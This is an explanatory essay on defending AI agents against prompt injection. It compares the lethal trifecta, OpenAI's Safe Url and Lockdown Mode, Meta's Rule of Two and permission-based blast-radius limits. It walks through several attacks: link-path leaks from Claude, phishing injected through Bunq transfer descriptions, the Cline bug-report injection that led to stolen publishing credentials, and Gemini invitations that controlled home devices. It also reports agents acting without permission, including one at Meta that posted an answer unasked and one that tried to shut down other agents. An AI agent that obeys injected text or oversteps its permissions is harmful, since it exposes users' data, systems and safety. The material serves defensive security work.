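OpenAI's Safe Url check tries to separate such links from harmless ones. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company runs a crawler that scans the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations. When the agent is about to load an address, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Any other address triggers a warning or a block.

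OpenAI thought a list of trusted sites was not enough because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

The company claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. Even that guarantee has a gap, which Rehberger describes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. An attacker who can see which public pages the agent opens can learn something from its choices, as OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges. This reveals little information, but a little is enough if the secret is whether a company plans to make an acquisition. Rehberger also points out that the check protects only products that use it, and that OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version. He had reported the original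 weakness in early 2023.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a blunter control, for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a deterministic setting for people at higher risk, such as executives. With it on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off file downloads, web images in answers, and the modes for long research tasks and for acting on websites.

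Willison welcomed the mode because it doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that the mode wasn't meant for everyone, but that losing features was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

Lockdown Mode still leaves several routes open for attack. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In workplaces, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, which administrators have to review themselves. Hostile instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer.

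Anthropic's developer page *Web fetch tool* states that the tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. This blocks the simplest kind of data theft, in which Claude writes the secret into an address and visits it. In September 2025, Willison pointed out that this protection can fail because many applications paste outside text into what the software treats as the user's message, so an attacker's address can count as one that the user supplied. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests turning the tool off or limiting it to known safe domains where theft is a concern.

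The rule in the Claude chat application had a larger gap. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, described an attack by Ayush Paul, who had noticed that Claude could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that offered Claude a series of links, and the path it took through them disclosed the user's name, home city and employer, private data that Claude had from earlier conversations. Claude composed none of the addresses itself, so the attack did not break the rule. Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages.

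This gap and the remaining leak in Safe Url have the same cause. Both checks stop an agent from writing a secret into a new address, but the agent can still convey information by choosing among existing addresses. Anthropic's fix leaves Claude fewer addresses to choose from, but makes it less useful for following references from one source to the next.

### What the trifecta leaves out

Every control described so far addresses data theft, which is all that the trifecta covers. In *New prompt injection papers*, from November, Willison (2025) called this the "one problem" with his idea. It "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", he wrote, and there are "even nastier risks" for agents with tools. He was praising Meta's rule, which adds changes of state to the list. His June post had already described an attack that does more than steal data, in which someone emails an assistant instructions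 to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

An agent that can't reach private data doesn't have the lethal trifecta, but an attacker could still make it delete files or spend money. Under Invariant Labs' rule, an agent working on the Pacman game can't open the user's private repositories. If the user also lets it delete files and accept code changes, a hostile issue could make it delete the game or add malicious code that other people will download. Similarly, if an agent that orders office supplies reads suppliers' web pages, and a separate payment service holds the card details, a hostile page might get the agent to buy from the attacker's shop, even though the attacker learns no secrets.

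An agent with access to private data can cause harm even if it has no way to send that data out. Suppose a clinic's assistant reads forms that patients fill in and updates their records. It has no email or web access, and the software that displays its answers loads no images. A form with hostile instructions could still make it cancel other patients' appointments or remove an allergy from a record, and a patient could be hurt as a result.

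OpenAI's advice to administrators who use Lockdown Mode also overlooks unauthorized actions that don't leak data. OpenAI tells them to allow apps to make changes only when they are confident that a malicious person couldn't see the result. That is a sensible test for leaks, but the clinic's assistant would pass it. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode does prevent many unauthorized actions, because it turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and blocks some changes through apps. This protection is a by-product of its limits on outside connections, though, and Lockdown Mode doesn't change Codex's network access.

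Methods of blocking external communication differ in whether they also prevent unauthorized changes. In the Supabase case, the data left through a write to the database, so making the connector read-only would have stopped the theft and prevented the agent from corrupting records. Checking web addresses, as Safe Url does, removes external communication from the trifecta too, but the agent can still write to the database.

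Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organization OWASP, made a broader version of this criticism at a conference in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), he said that the trifecta and Meta's rule help limit damage but are not "complete defenses", and that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. This is unsurprising for unauthorized actions, which don't require access to private data.

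TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* reports that security analysts disagree about which three properties make up the trifecta, and that some include the power to change other systems, for example by modifying databases. An analyst who replaced external communication with that power would flag the clinic's assistant but could miss one that leaks the same patients' records by loading an image.

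## Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025, Meta proposed a rule that puts external communication and changes of state on the same list. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
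- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The limit applies to one session at a time, so a developer can split a job that needs all three properties into two sessions, as long as no hostile text carries over in saved notes. If an agent needs all three in the same session, Meta requires at least supervision "via human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation".

Meta offers the Rule of Two as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection. It doesn't claim that the rule prevents an agent's own mistakes or the spread of spam, and it calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

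### The browser rule behind it

Meta's rule takes its name and format from a 2019 rule in Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had pointed out in August that this rule resembled his trifecta.

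In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. An attacker who sends a malformed image can sometimes exploit such a mistake to run code on the victim's computer. A program with high privilege can do whatever the user can do. Chrome's security team will generally refuse a change that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. The programmer then has to rewrite the image decoder in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox (a process stripped of most permissions), or accept only files from a source that the browser can verify. The team had good reason to concentrate on memory, since in March 2019 all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

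Unlike Meta's list, Chromium's includes the weakness itself, an unsafe language, which a programmer can replace. Every current language model has a corresponding weakness, sometimes obeying the wrong text, that an agent's developer can't remove. If Chromium's rule applied unchanged to agents, every agent would start with one of its two allowed properties, so its developer would have to choose between untrusted input and high privilege. That is nearly the same as the two-condition test for unauthorized actions. Meta's list still has three items because it splits privilege into what the agent can reach, [B], and what it can do, [C].

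Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* is blunter than Meta's advice. It tells programmers who build language models into the browser to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. They may not use a model to clean up untrusted data, because the output is as untrustworthy as the input.

### Meta's examples

Meta describes three ways Email-Bot could satisfy the rule. As a [BC] agent, it would read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. As an [AC] agent, it would run in a test environment with no real mail. As an [AB] agent, it would send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checked the draft.

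Meta's three other hypothetical agents are more realistic, and each has a different property restricted.

The travel assistant, an [AB] agent, searches the web for destinations and holds the user's personal details to make bookings. Meta restricts [C] by requiring the user to confirm every reservation or payment and by letting the assistant open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself.

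The browsing researcher is an [AC] agent. It fills in forms, sends many requests to arbitrary addresses and reads whatever comes back. Meta restricts [B] by running the browser in a sandbox where the user isn't logged in to any accounts. The agent gets little private information beyond the user's request, and the user learns how the agent might share it.

The internal coder, a [BC] agent, writes and runs code across a company's own systems, including live ones. Its developers restrict [A] so that it can work at scale with few human interruptions. A filter controls what enters the context window based on "author lineage", meaning who wrote each piece of data, and people review items it wrongly excludes.

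The travel assistant can still make bookings, and Meta counts it as [AB] only because a person confirms each one. We could just as well say that it has all three properties and works under supervision, which the rule also allows, so two reviewers might agree on every fact and still classify it differently. In notes on Meta's post, one security practitioner liked the restriction on web addresses because it limits what a tool will accept without removing the tool. Ordinary software can also enforce that restriction. The confirmation step is weaker because it works only if the user pays attention, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Yet Meta's claim that the framework reduces the severity of risks "deterministically" covers both controls.

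### Switching pairs during a session

An agent can change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, it starts as [AC], reading the internet and communicating freely. It then makes a one-way switch to [B], with communication disabled while it works with internal systems.

The switch works because software can turn off the agent's tools at any moment, whereas whatever the agent has read stays in its context window until the session ends. So the order of events should be as follows:

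1. The agent reads public pages and uses its communication tools while it has no access to anything private.
2. Software disables those tools.
3. The agent gets access to the internal systems, with the strangers' text still in its context.
4. The tools stay off until the session ends.

Turning them back on at step 4 would combine all three properties, so they stay off once disabled. Let A and B now mean that untrusted text and private data have already entered the context. Software may then allow C only while A ∧ B is false. An agent could likewise start with private files and working tools, then lose the tools just before opening its first outside document.

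Meta's example mentions disabling communication but not write access. If a developer follows it literally and the internal system is a customer database, the agent can no longer send the records to anyone, but the stranger's text is still in its context and could make it alter or delete them. The developer has to disable both communication and write access, which is easy to miss because [C] covers both. Meta says that it left out the details for brevity, and it does tell readers to look for whatever breaks the chain from [A] through [B] to [C].

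### What each combination allows

The table below covers harm through prompt injection only, not an agent's own mistakes.

| Properties | Can an attacker cause a leak? | Can an attacker cause an unauthorized action? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Nothing further |
| [A] | No | No | The agent can still give its user a false answer |
| [B] | No | No | No attacker can write anything the agent reads |
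| [C] | No | No | No attacker can write anything the agent reads |
| [AB] | No | No | Software closes every route out, including images and links, and nobody acts on a false answer |
| [AC] | Only of what the user typed in | Yes, but on Meta's reading of [B], only on systems that don't matter | Whether [B] covers everything worth protecting |
| [BC] | No | No | The trusted sources contain no text from an attacker |
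| [ABC] | Yes | Yes | How good the supervision is |

The browsing researcher in the [AC] row can still leak a little private data, because Meta lets it keep the user's original request, which may itself be sensitive. If someone asks for the latest treatments for their illness, a hostile page could make the agent reveal their diagnosis.

In the three rows with a permitted pair, the answers are only as good as the conditions in the last column.

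### Untrusted input with the power to change things

Meta's diagram of the rule has three overlapping circles. According to a description of Meta's original post, the first version labelled the overlap of any two circles "Safe" and the centre, where all three met, "Danger". Willison had praised the rule, but after more thought he rejected the "Safe" label for [AC], because that pair can do harm even without private data. He also saw that an exception for one pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

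Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who had shared the post, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but not with any system that matters for its user's security. He gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox or isolated from a company's live systems. One of the post's authors added that following the rule is necessary but not sufficient for security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

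On this broader reading, the rule covers the cases that the trifecta missed. The clinic's assistant and an Email-Bot that can delete mail both have all three properties, so both need supervision. The rule also agrees with the earlier formula for an unauthorized action, which required a tool whose effect matters, if we read [C] as requiring the tool and [B] as requiring that its effect matters.

But the reply makes the rule look circular. If a sensitive system is one where misuse would do serious harm, an agent without [B] is lower risk by definition, because it can't do serious harm. A developer who wants to know whether an [AC] agent is acceptable first has to work out whether misuse of anything it can access could cause serious harm, which was the original question.

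Developers can avoid this circularity if they can identify the sensitive systems without considering the agent. Chromium's rule has this advantage because a process's privilege depends largely on the account it runs under, which an engineer can look up. Many companies can do something similar, since they already separate live systems from test systems and record which credentials give access to which systems. A sandbox with no credentials and no connection to the live systems lacks [B], whatever an attacker persuades the agent to try. The rule is useful here because the developer can remove the agent's access and need not worry about what it does.

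A person who runs an agent on a home laptop usually has no such inventory, and the rule can't determine whether the family calendar is a sensitive system. If a hostile web page gets the agent to delete an entry, the harm is trivial when the entry is a reminder to buy milk and serious when it is a hospital appointment. The user may well decide based on how bad the result would be.

Ayzenberg's reply also refers only to security outcomes for the agent's user, which leaves out harm to other people. The browsing researcher can submit forms on any website. If hijacked, it could make false bookings at a restaurant, post abuse in a comment section or flood a small site with requests, all without touching the user's accounts. The agent would still fall under "lower risk" in Meta's diagram, even though the false bookings would lose the restaurant money.

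Others also tend to lose the broad reading of [B] when they restate the rule. Oso, which sells access-control software, summarises the second property as accessing sensitive data. Databricks, a data platform company, copies Meta's wording correctly but then explains it as the ability to read or interact with sensitive user data. Suppose an agent reads public weather reports and operates the sluice gates of a reservoir. It handles no private data, so a developer who had learned the rule from either explanation could approve it. Under Meta's wording the developer should not, because the gates are plainly a sensitive system.

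The [AC] pair is strongest when a developer removes access completely. OpenAI did this with the "logged out mode" of its Atlas browser, which lets ChatGPT act on websites without the user's credentials. Willison called the mode very smart and often lets his own coding agents use a browser the same way. In August 2026, he agreed with Rehberger that unattended coding agents belong in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to cloud credentials or home directories. Following that advice removes [B] and much of [C]. Willison also accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack on Claude Code was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the web page. A sandbox limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

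### When the harm passes through the user

An [AB] agent reads untrusted text and private data but cannot act or communicate without supervision, so on its own it can only answer its user. An attacker can still do a lot through those answers, as the Dutch bank Bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, found out.

Bunq's app includes an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security firm, Blue41. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and wrote hostile instructions in the transfer's description field. The instructions took effect only when the customer asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The software then loaded the transactions, including the description, into the context window, and the assistant showed the customer a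 phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

The customer had no reason to be suspicious, because the message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real payments from the account history, which the assistant could see. At two cents each, reaching 10,000 customers would cost €200, if the attacker had their account numbers. Bunq already had guardrails, but the text in the description did not look malicious by itself. Vissers and Van hamme say that it became dangerous only once the assistant had retrieved it and used it to write an answer.

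This was a controlled demonstration reported by the firm that ran it, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable. The attack needed only the assistant's abilities to read and to answer. By the definitions used here, the assistant did not leak anything, because it showed private details only to their owner, and it took no unauthorized action. The theft would happen later, when the customer typed a password into the wrong page.

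A defender of the rule could fairly say that Bunq's assistant was not an [AB] agent, because Willison counts a link that the user can click as external communication. One remedy that Blue41 discussed with the bank was to restrict outbound links. But a false message can also ask the customer to call a phone number, which no limit on the assistant's web access would stop. Another remedy was to keep transaction descriptions out of the context unless the question requires them. This reduces [A] but can't remove it, because a customer who asks what a payment was for needs the description. Blue41 and Bunq confirmed together that the bank's fixes had closed the hole.

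Meta's rule sets misinformation aside as a lower-consequence outcome, but a March 2026 incident at Meta suggests that a wrong answer can have serious results. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed it and, for over two hours, exposed large amounts of data to engineers who weren't entitled to see it. Nobody reported an injection, and Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", but it gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. An attacker who can choose an agent's advice should be able to do more damage than this accident did.

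### Who decides which sources are trusted

A [BC] agent can access private data and act through tools. Its safety depends on attackers being unable to write anything it reads, so someone has to vouch for every source.

Chromium's rule treats a source as trustworthy only if the browser can prove cryptographically that the data came from a business the browser's developers trust, such as another Alphabet company in Chrome's case. The proof depends on keys and signatures, so nobody has to judge whether a file looks suspicious. This test also suits its purpose because the same company writes the browser and the file.

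Meta's examples use looser tests. Email-Bot trusts mail from close friends, but a stranger may control a friend's account, and friends forward messages that other people wrote. The internal coder uses the author-lineage filter, but in notes on Meta's post, the practitioner objects that most commits (saved changes to a codebase) aren't signed, so the filter often can't confirm who wrote the code. Even a valid signature shows only who submitted a change. An honest engineer may paste in an error log that contains text typed by a customer, and the filter will attribute all of it to the engineer.

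Trusted tools can also carry hostile instructions. According to Search Engine Journal, Chrome has warned developers that when agents use tools provided by websites, even a trusted tool can return such instructions if its output includes comments, reviews or forum posts from other people. Databricks makes the same point about company databases, where a single table may hold order records alongside support conversations and feedback from a web form. It advises developers to ask whether an outsider could have influenced any part of the data. That is the right question, but answering it may mean tracing each field back to where it was first entered. Biba found the same difficulty in policing indirect sabotage.

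The [BC] pair is therefore most convincing for narrow jobs. If an agent reads only measurements from the company's own machines, in a fixed numerical format, its input can reasonably be called trusted. If it reads the company's wiki, bug reports and code, its input can be trusted only if everyone who can write there is careful about what they paste. Because [BC] agents have both sensitive access and tools that can take action, an attacker who gets past the filter once can use both.

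### Three further objections

[C] covers two abilities, changing state and communicating externally, and the one-way switch showed how a developer can remove one and overlook the other. Grouping them makes some sense, because some tools, such as Email-Bot's send tool, do both and would appear twice in a list that separated them. *ROPE* (2026), a proposed defence against indirect injection, also groups them. It defines a state-changing tool as one that alters the world outside the agent's context or sends data out of it, and treats all other tools as read-only.

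Grouping communication with state change does less harm in *ROPE*, which uses the grouping to decide which calls to check. The defence has to stop any call to a tool in this group that carries a sensitive value chosen by the attacker, or that the attacker induced and nobody requested. The check is the same whether the call would leak something or delete it. Meta uses the grouping to count properties, and a developer who stops after counting two may not notice which of the two harms is still possible. Separate letters for communication and state change would be clearer, but the rule would then cover four properties, and some pairs of them would already be dangerous.

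A more practical complaint is that useful agents need all three properties. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness" and describes pilot projects that failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. Databricks likewise found that most agents need some degree of all three. Meta answers that such agents may run under supervision. It admits that this suits background processes poorly, since stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective, and hopes that automated overseers will eventually give the approval instead.

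That hope is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule. Meta limits agents because models can't reliably refuse injected instructions, and an automated overseer is usually another model. To keep the overseer of its Chrome agent away from the attacker's text, Google describes using a second model that sees only metadata about each proposed action, not the unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Whether people or models make better approvers is an empirical question, and the evidence on human confirmation is not encouraging. Another reply to the complaint is that a rule can be useful even if people break it. Chromium's engineers admit that some of their code violates the Rule of 2, including network code on Windows. They track the violations and focus on preventing new ones.

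The count also doesn't reflect severity. The rule sets the same requirements for a [BC] agent that books meeting rooms and one that deploys code to a hospital's live systems. If the source filter fails, the first agent double-books a room, while the second could deploy an attacker's code to systems that patients depend on.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) shows what a graded list might look like. It lists ten combinations of capabilities that are dangerous when brought together by separate skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Some combinations are pairs, such as file reading and outbound network access, which are enough for data theft, or credential access and outbound network access, which are enough to steal passwords. The paper grades combinations that involve credentials as critical and ordinary data theft as high. It leaves untrusted content off the list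 because it treats it as the way an attack arrives, not as something a skill can do. This amounts to assuming that an attacker's text will reach the agent somehow, which is the safer assumption for agents that read from many sources.

Meta's defenders can answer that a count takes a minute, while a severity assessment can take weeks. A minimum bar that busy developers will apply may prevent more harm than a careful method that they skip. This is a good argument for starting with the count but not for relying on it alone. Meta would probably agree, since it also insists on least privilege.

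### Adoption and revision in 2026

In March, Databricks (2026) released version 3.0 of its AI security framework, which adds 35 risks specific to agents. Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues introduced it in *Agentic AI Security* using Meta's three properties, although they labeled them the lethal trifecta. They tell developers that removing any one of the three breaks the attack chain, whether by narrowing permissions, adding a human checkpoint or validating the agent's intent before it picks a tool. Of these measures, only narrowing permissions is certain to remove a property.

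Databricks' separate guide to prompt injection revises the rule. Databricks still calls removing a property the most effective defence, but since most agents need all three, the guide gives nine controls for hardening each of them. Its example is Social Gauge, an agent that compares social media posts about a retailer's products with the retailer's customer records. The agent runs with the permissions of the person using it, so if it is hijacked, it can reach only what that person could. Outbound connections are off by default, and administrators approve the few destinations the agent needs.

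The guide also describes an attack in which a hostile post makes the agent alter internal data to influence later business decisions. Blocking outbound connections does not prevent this. Databricks' other main safeguard keeps an agent in a development workspace from changing live data, but an agent that must write to live tables could still write false figures there.

Databricks tested its detectors by running a few hundred known attacks against a Llama model, and found that adding guardrails cut the success rate by more than 90%. But this test used only static attacks. In the study that Willison discussed alongside Meta's rule, Nasr and colleagues beat Meta's PromptGuard detector 94% of the time with automated adaptive attacks, compared with 26% for static ones. Databricks used Prompt Guard 2, from the same family, against two of the three kinds of attack it tested. It doesn't claim that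 its filters stop every attack, but anyone who adopts the hardened version of the rule gives up the main attraction of the original, which was that leaving out a property protects the agent without relying on a detector.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reported in September on guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and Amazon's cloud division. The guidance keeps Willison's three properties, which include external communication but not state change, and warns against giving all three to any one component. It handles harmful actions separately. A policy engine outside the model refuses every tool call that no rule permits, high-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, and backups are stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them. This avoids the problem of one letter covering both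 kinds of harm, because each has its own controls.

The name has also caught on. Oso calls Meta's rule an emerging standard, and the newsletter The Neuron reported that Nvidia's Brev team has an internal "Rule of Two."

Meta's engineers use agents for tasks much like those of the hypothetical internal coder. @Scale's *Our Journey to Safely Unleash Agents at Meta Scale* (2026), which summarises a July conference talk, describes agents that debug hardware failures and repair outages, with guardrails to prevent destructive actions. A June talk, also summarised by @Scale (2026), presented a layered defence built around "Isolation Domains" for agents that spread sensitive data into logs and tool outputs faster than controls designed for people can track. Both defences do more than filter what an agent reads. An agent with access to live systems can destroy something by mistake, a risk that Meta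 excluded from the rule at the start.

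## How the possible damage grows with permission to write

The damage an agent can do, whether by mistake or because an attacker steered it, depends on what its tools let it complete. Meta's rule puts every change of state in one category, although moving a meeting and wiping a database are very different. A designer can instead rank permissions by the worst result a hijacked agent could complete without anyone else's approval.

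| Permission | Worst result a hijacked agent could complete alone | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A false answer, or a leak if the agent has a way to send data out | Correcting the answer (nothing undoes a leak) |
| Draft | A misleading draft that waits for a person | Deleting the draft |
| Make reversible changes | Many wrong edits before anyone notices | Restoring earlier versions |
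| Make irreversible changes | A message already sent, or a deletion with no backup | Apology or compensation |
| Run code | Anything that the machine's files, credentials and network connections allow | Rebuilding the machine and replacing every credential on it |
| Control equipment | Injury or damage to property | Repair, where repair is possible |

These are typical worst cases, and the order has exceptions. An agent that runs code in an empty sandbox with no network connection can do less harm than one that deletes mail, and an agent that controls a desk lamp does not endanger lives. Running code ranks high because it removes the limits set by a list of tools. An agent with only a delete tool can only delete, while one with a command line can do whatever the machine's user account can do, including things the developer never considered.

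Reversible changes can also cause serious harm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, graded disruption by how hard it is to undo. On its scale, a disruption is minor if the user only has to turn a light back on or reschedule a deleted meeting, and critical if the user loses control of an account. But somebody has to notice a change before undoing it. If a hostile form made the clinic's assistant remove an allergy from a record, a nurse could easily put it back, but that would be little use if a doctor had already prescribed the drug.

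### Too much functionality, permission or autonomy

The general problem is usually called excessive agency, which OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the vulnerability that lets a system do damage when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to go wrong. This definition includes an agent's own mistakes, which Meta left out of its rule. A system has agency in OWASP's sense when its developer lets it call functions or work with other systems, and often the model chooses which function to use.

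OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, which are easy to picture in an Email-Bot whose only job is to summarise mail:

- Excessive functionality means tools that the job doesn't need, such as a mail connector that can also delete.
- Excessive permissions mean that a necessary tool can reach too much. The connector might log in with an account that can open every mailbox in the company.
- Excessive autonomy means that the agent can complete a serious step with nobody checking it.

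To address each cause, Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends giving the model as few tools and Android permissions as possible, making each tool do one specific thing, and asking a person to approve high-impact operations.

What counts as "excessive" depends on the job, however. If Email-Bot's job is to clear out old mail, its delete tool isn't excessive, but a hijacked Email-Bot can still delete the wrong mail. A developer who has removed all the excess still needs to know how much harm is possible.

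### Measuring the harm that remains

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, offers three measures:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can get at, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the company has enforced its security controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious result that the agent can bring about before it needs a separate decision from someone or something else.

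Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. Its reachable surface is large because it can open sensitive records. Approval limits what it can send in replies, but the agent has already read the records and could still disclose them by another permitted route. A developer who considered only the agent's ability to send replies would underestimate the blast radius.

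OpenAI's other example is a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. Text hidden in the project tells it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence here, so the project's own rules should block both changes, and the agent's credentials should let it propose a fix but not merge one. A hijacked agent could still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the change would not reach the live product without another decision.

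Only enforced controls, such as removing the delete permission, reduce the possible damage. Forbidding deletion in the system prompt leaves it unchanged, because injected text may persuade the model to ignore that instruction.

### What one success can cost

The maximum completed effect matters so much because attackers can usually try again. The figures below are an illustration and don't come from any test. Suppose that each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking an agent, about half the failure rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra in its own automated tests of indirect attacks. Suppose also that 1,000 such messages arrive and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the others. The chance of at least one success is then

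1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The average number of successes is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Now compare two caps. Under the narrow cap, a hijacked agent can damage 10 customer records before software stops it and asks for another decision. Under the wide cap, it can damage 10,000. If every success does as much damage as the cap allows, to different records each time, the average losses are:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Average records damaged, narrow cap | Average records damaged, wide cap |
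|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 100 |

Even if better training made the model a hundred times harder to hijack, the average loss under the wide cap would still be ten times the loss under the narrow cap with the original model. Robustness still matters because it lowers the loss under both caps, but a developer can change a cap in an afternoon and know exactly what it is.

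The weakest assumption is that the attempts are independent, because copies of one model tend to fall for the same trick. At the extreme, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 attempts succeed and a 99.9% chance that none do. The average loss stays the same, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are independent. But the worst case is far larger, at 10,000 records under the narrow cap and 10 million under the wide one. This is another reason to limit the total loss as well as the loss from each success.

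The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the cap. In several of the cases below, which include a real compromise and three controlled tests, the agent could do more than its list of permissions suggested.

| Target | Entry point | Permission used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue-handling agent (real compromise) | The title of a bug report | Running commands | Theft of publishing credentials, then an unauthorized release |
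| Gemini assistants (researchers' own accounts) | A calendar invitation, email or shared document | Home controls and phone apps | Windows opened, boiler switched on, user filmed |
| Agent in a laboratory deployment | A document that outsiders could edit | Administering a chat server, sending email | Members removed, attempts to shut down other agents |
| Operator of a simulated lunar habitat | Text attached to sensor reports | Setting equipment power | Life support switched off |

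### From a bug report to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding tool that programmers can install from several online sources, including npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025, its developers added an agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that anyone can file on GitHub. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could read the code but not change it, and could write only to the list of reports. It could also run commands on a temporary machine.

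An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title of a report and get the agent to run the attacker's code. The temporary machine and the process that published Cline's nightly test versions shared a cache of files saved for reuse. By altering files in that cache, the attacker could take control of the nightly process, which held the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that the credentials for test versions could also be used to publish official ones.

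Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. The company acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes it had removed the agent and begun replacing credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, an intruder used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

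The altered version added one step, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps and that can run commands on their computers. This version stayed up for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. This was mostly luck, since the intruder could have used the same token to distribute malware.

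Nobody has proved how the intruder got the token. Khan thought the issue-handling agent was the most obvious route but couldn't confirm it, although he found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. A later reconstruction, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, gives a firmer account, in which an intruder found Khan's test of the attack before he published it and then used the agent to steal the credentials.

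The agent did not publish the package itself, just as Email-Bot did not move any money in the earlier stolen-password example. Both cases show why a developer has to trace what a permission leads to. A reviewer who read Cline's settings would have seen an agent that could read public code and reply to strangers, but the agent could also reach the cache and, through it, the publishing credentials. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve official releases, but an intruder with the token could publish directly to npm without that approval.

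Rizwan concludes that giving a model a command line while it processes untrusted input is much like giving one to every GitHub user. Cline has limited any future automation of this kind to read-only access, with no command line. It also stopped using the shared cache in processes that handle publishing credentials, which limits how far an attacker can get even after compromising some other program.

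### Equipment in a home and in a simulated habitat

An attacker doesn't have to break into physical equipment to operate it if an assistant already controls it. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini through its website, its phone app and Google Assistant. They planted hostile text in an invitation, an email or a shared document. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar, the assistant read the text and used its own permissions to open the windows or turn on the boiler in the user's home. Other attacks deleted calendar events or opened the Zoom app and streamed video of the user.

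The researchers ran all of these demonstrations on their own accounts and told Google about them in February 2025. Google described the techniques as theoretical, but responded with extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected text.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their rating combines impact with likelihood, which they scored from six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. None of the six is a measured success rate, so the likelihood score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt much more than how often it works. Their impact scale also doesn't always rank actions above leaks. They rated an opened window as severe, because a burglar might climb through it, and stolen emails as critical.

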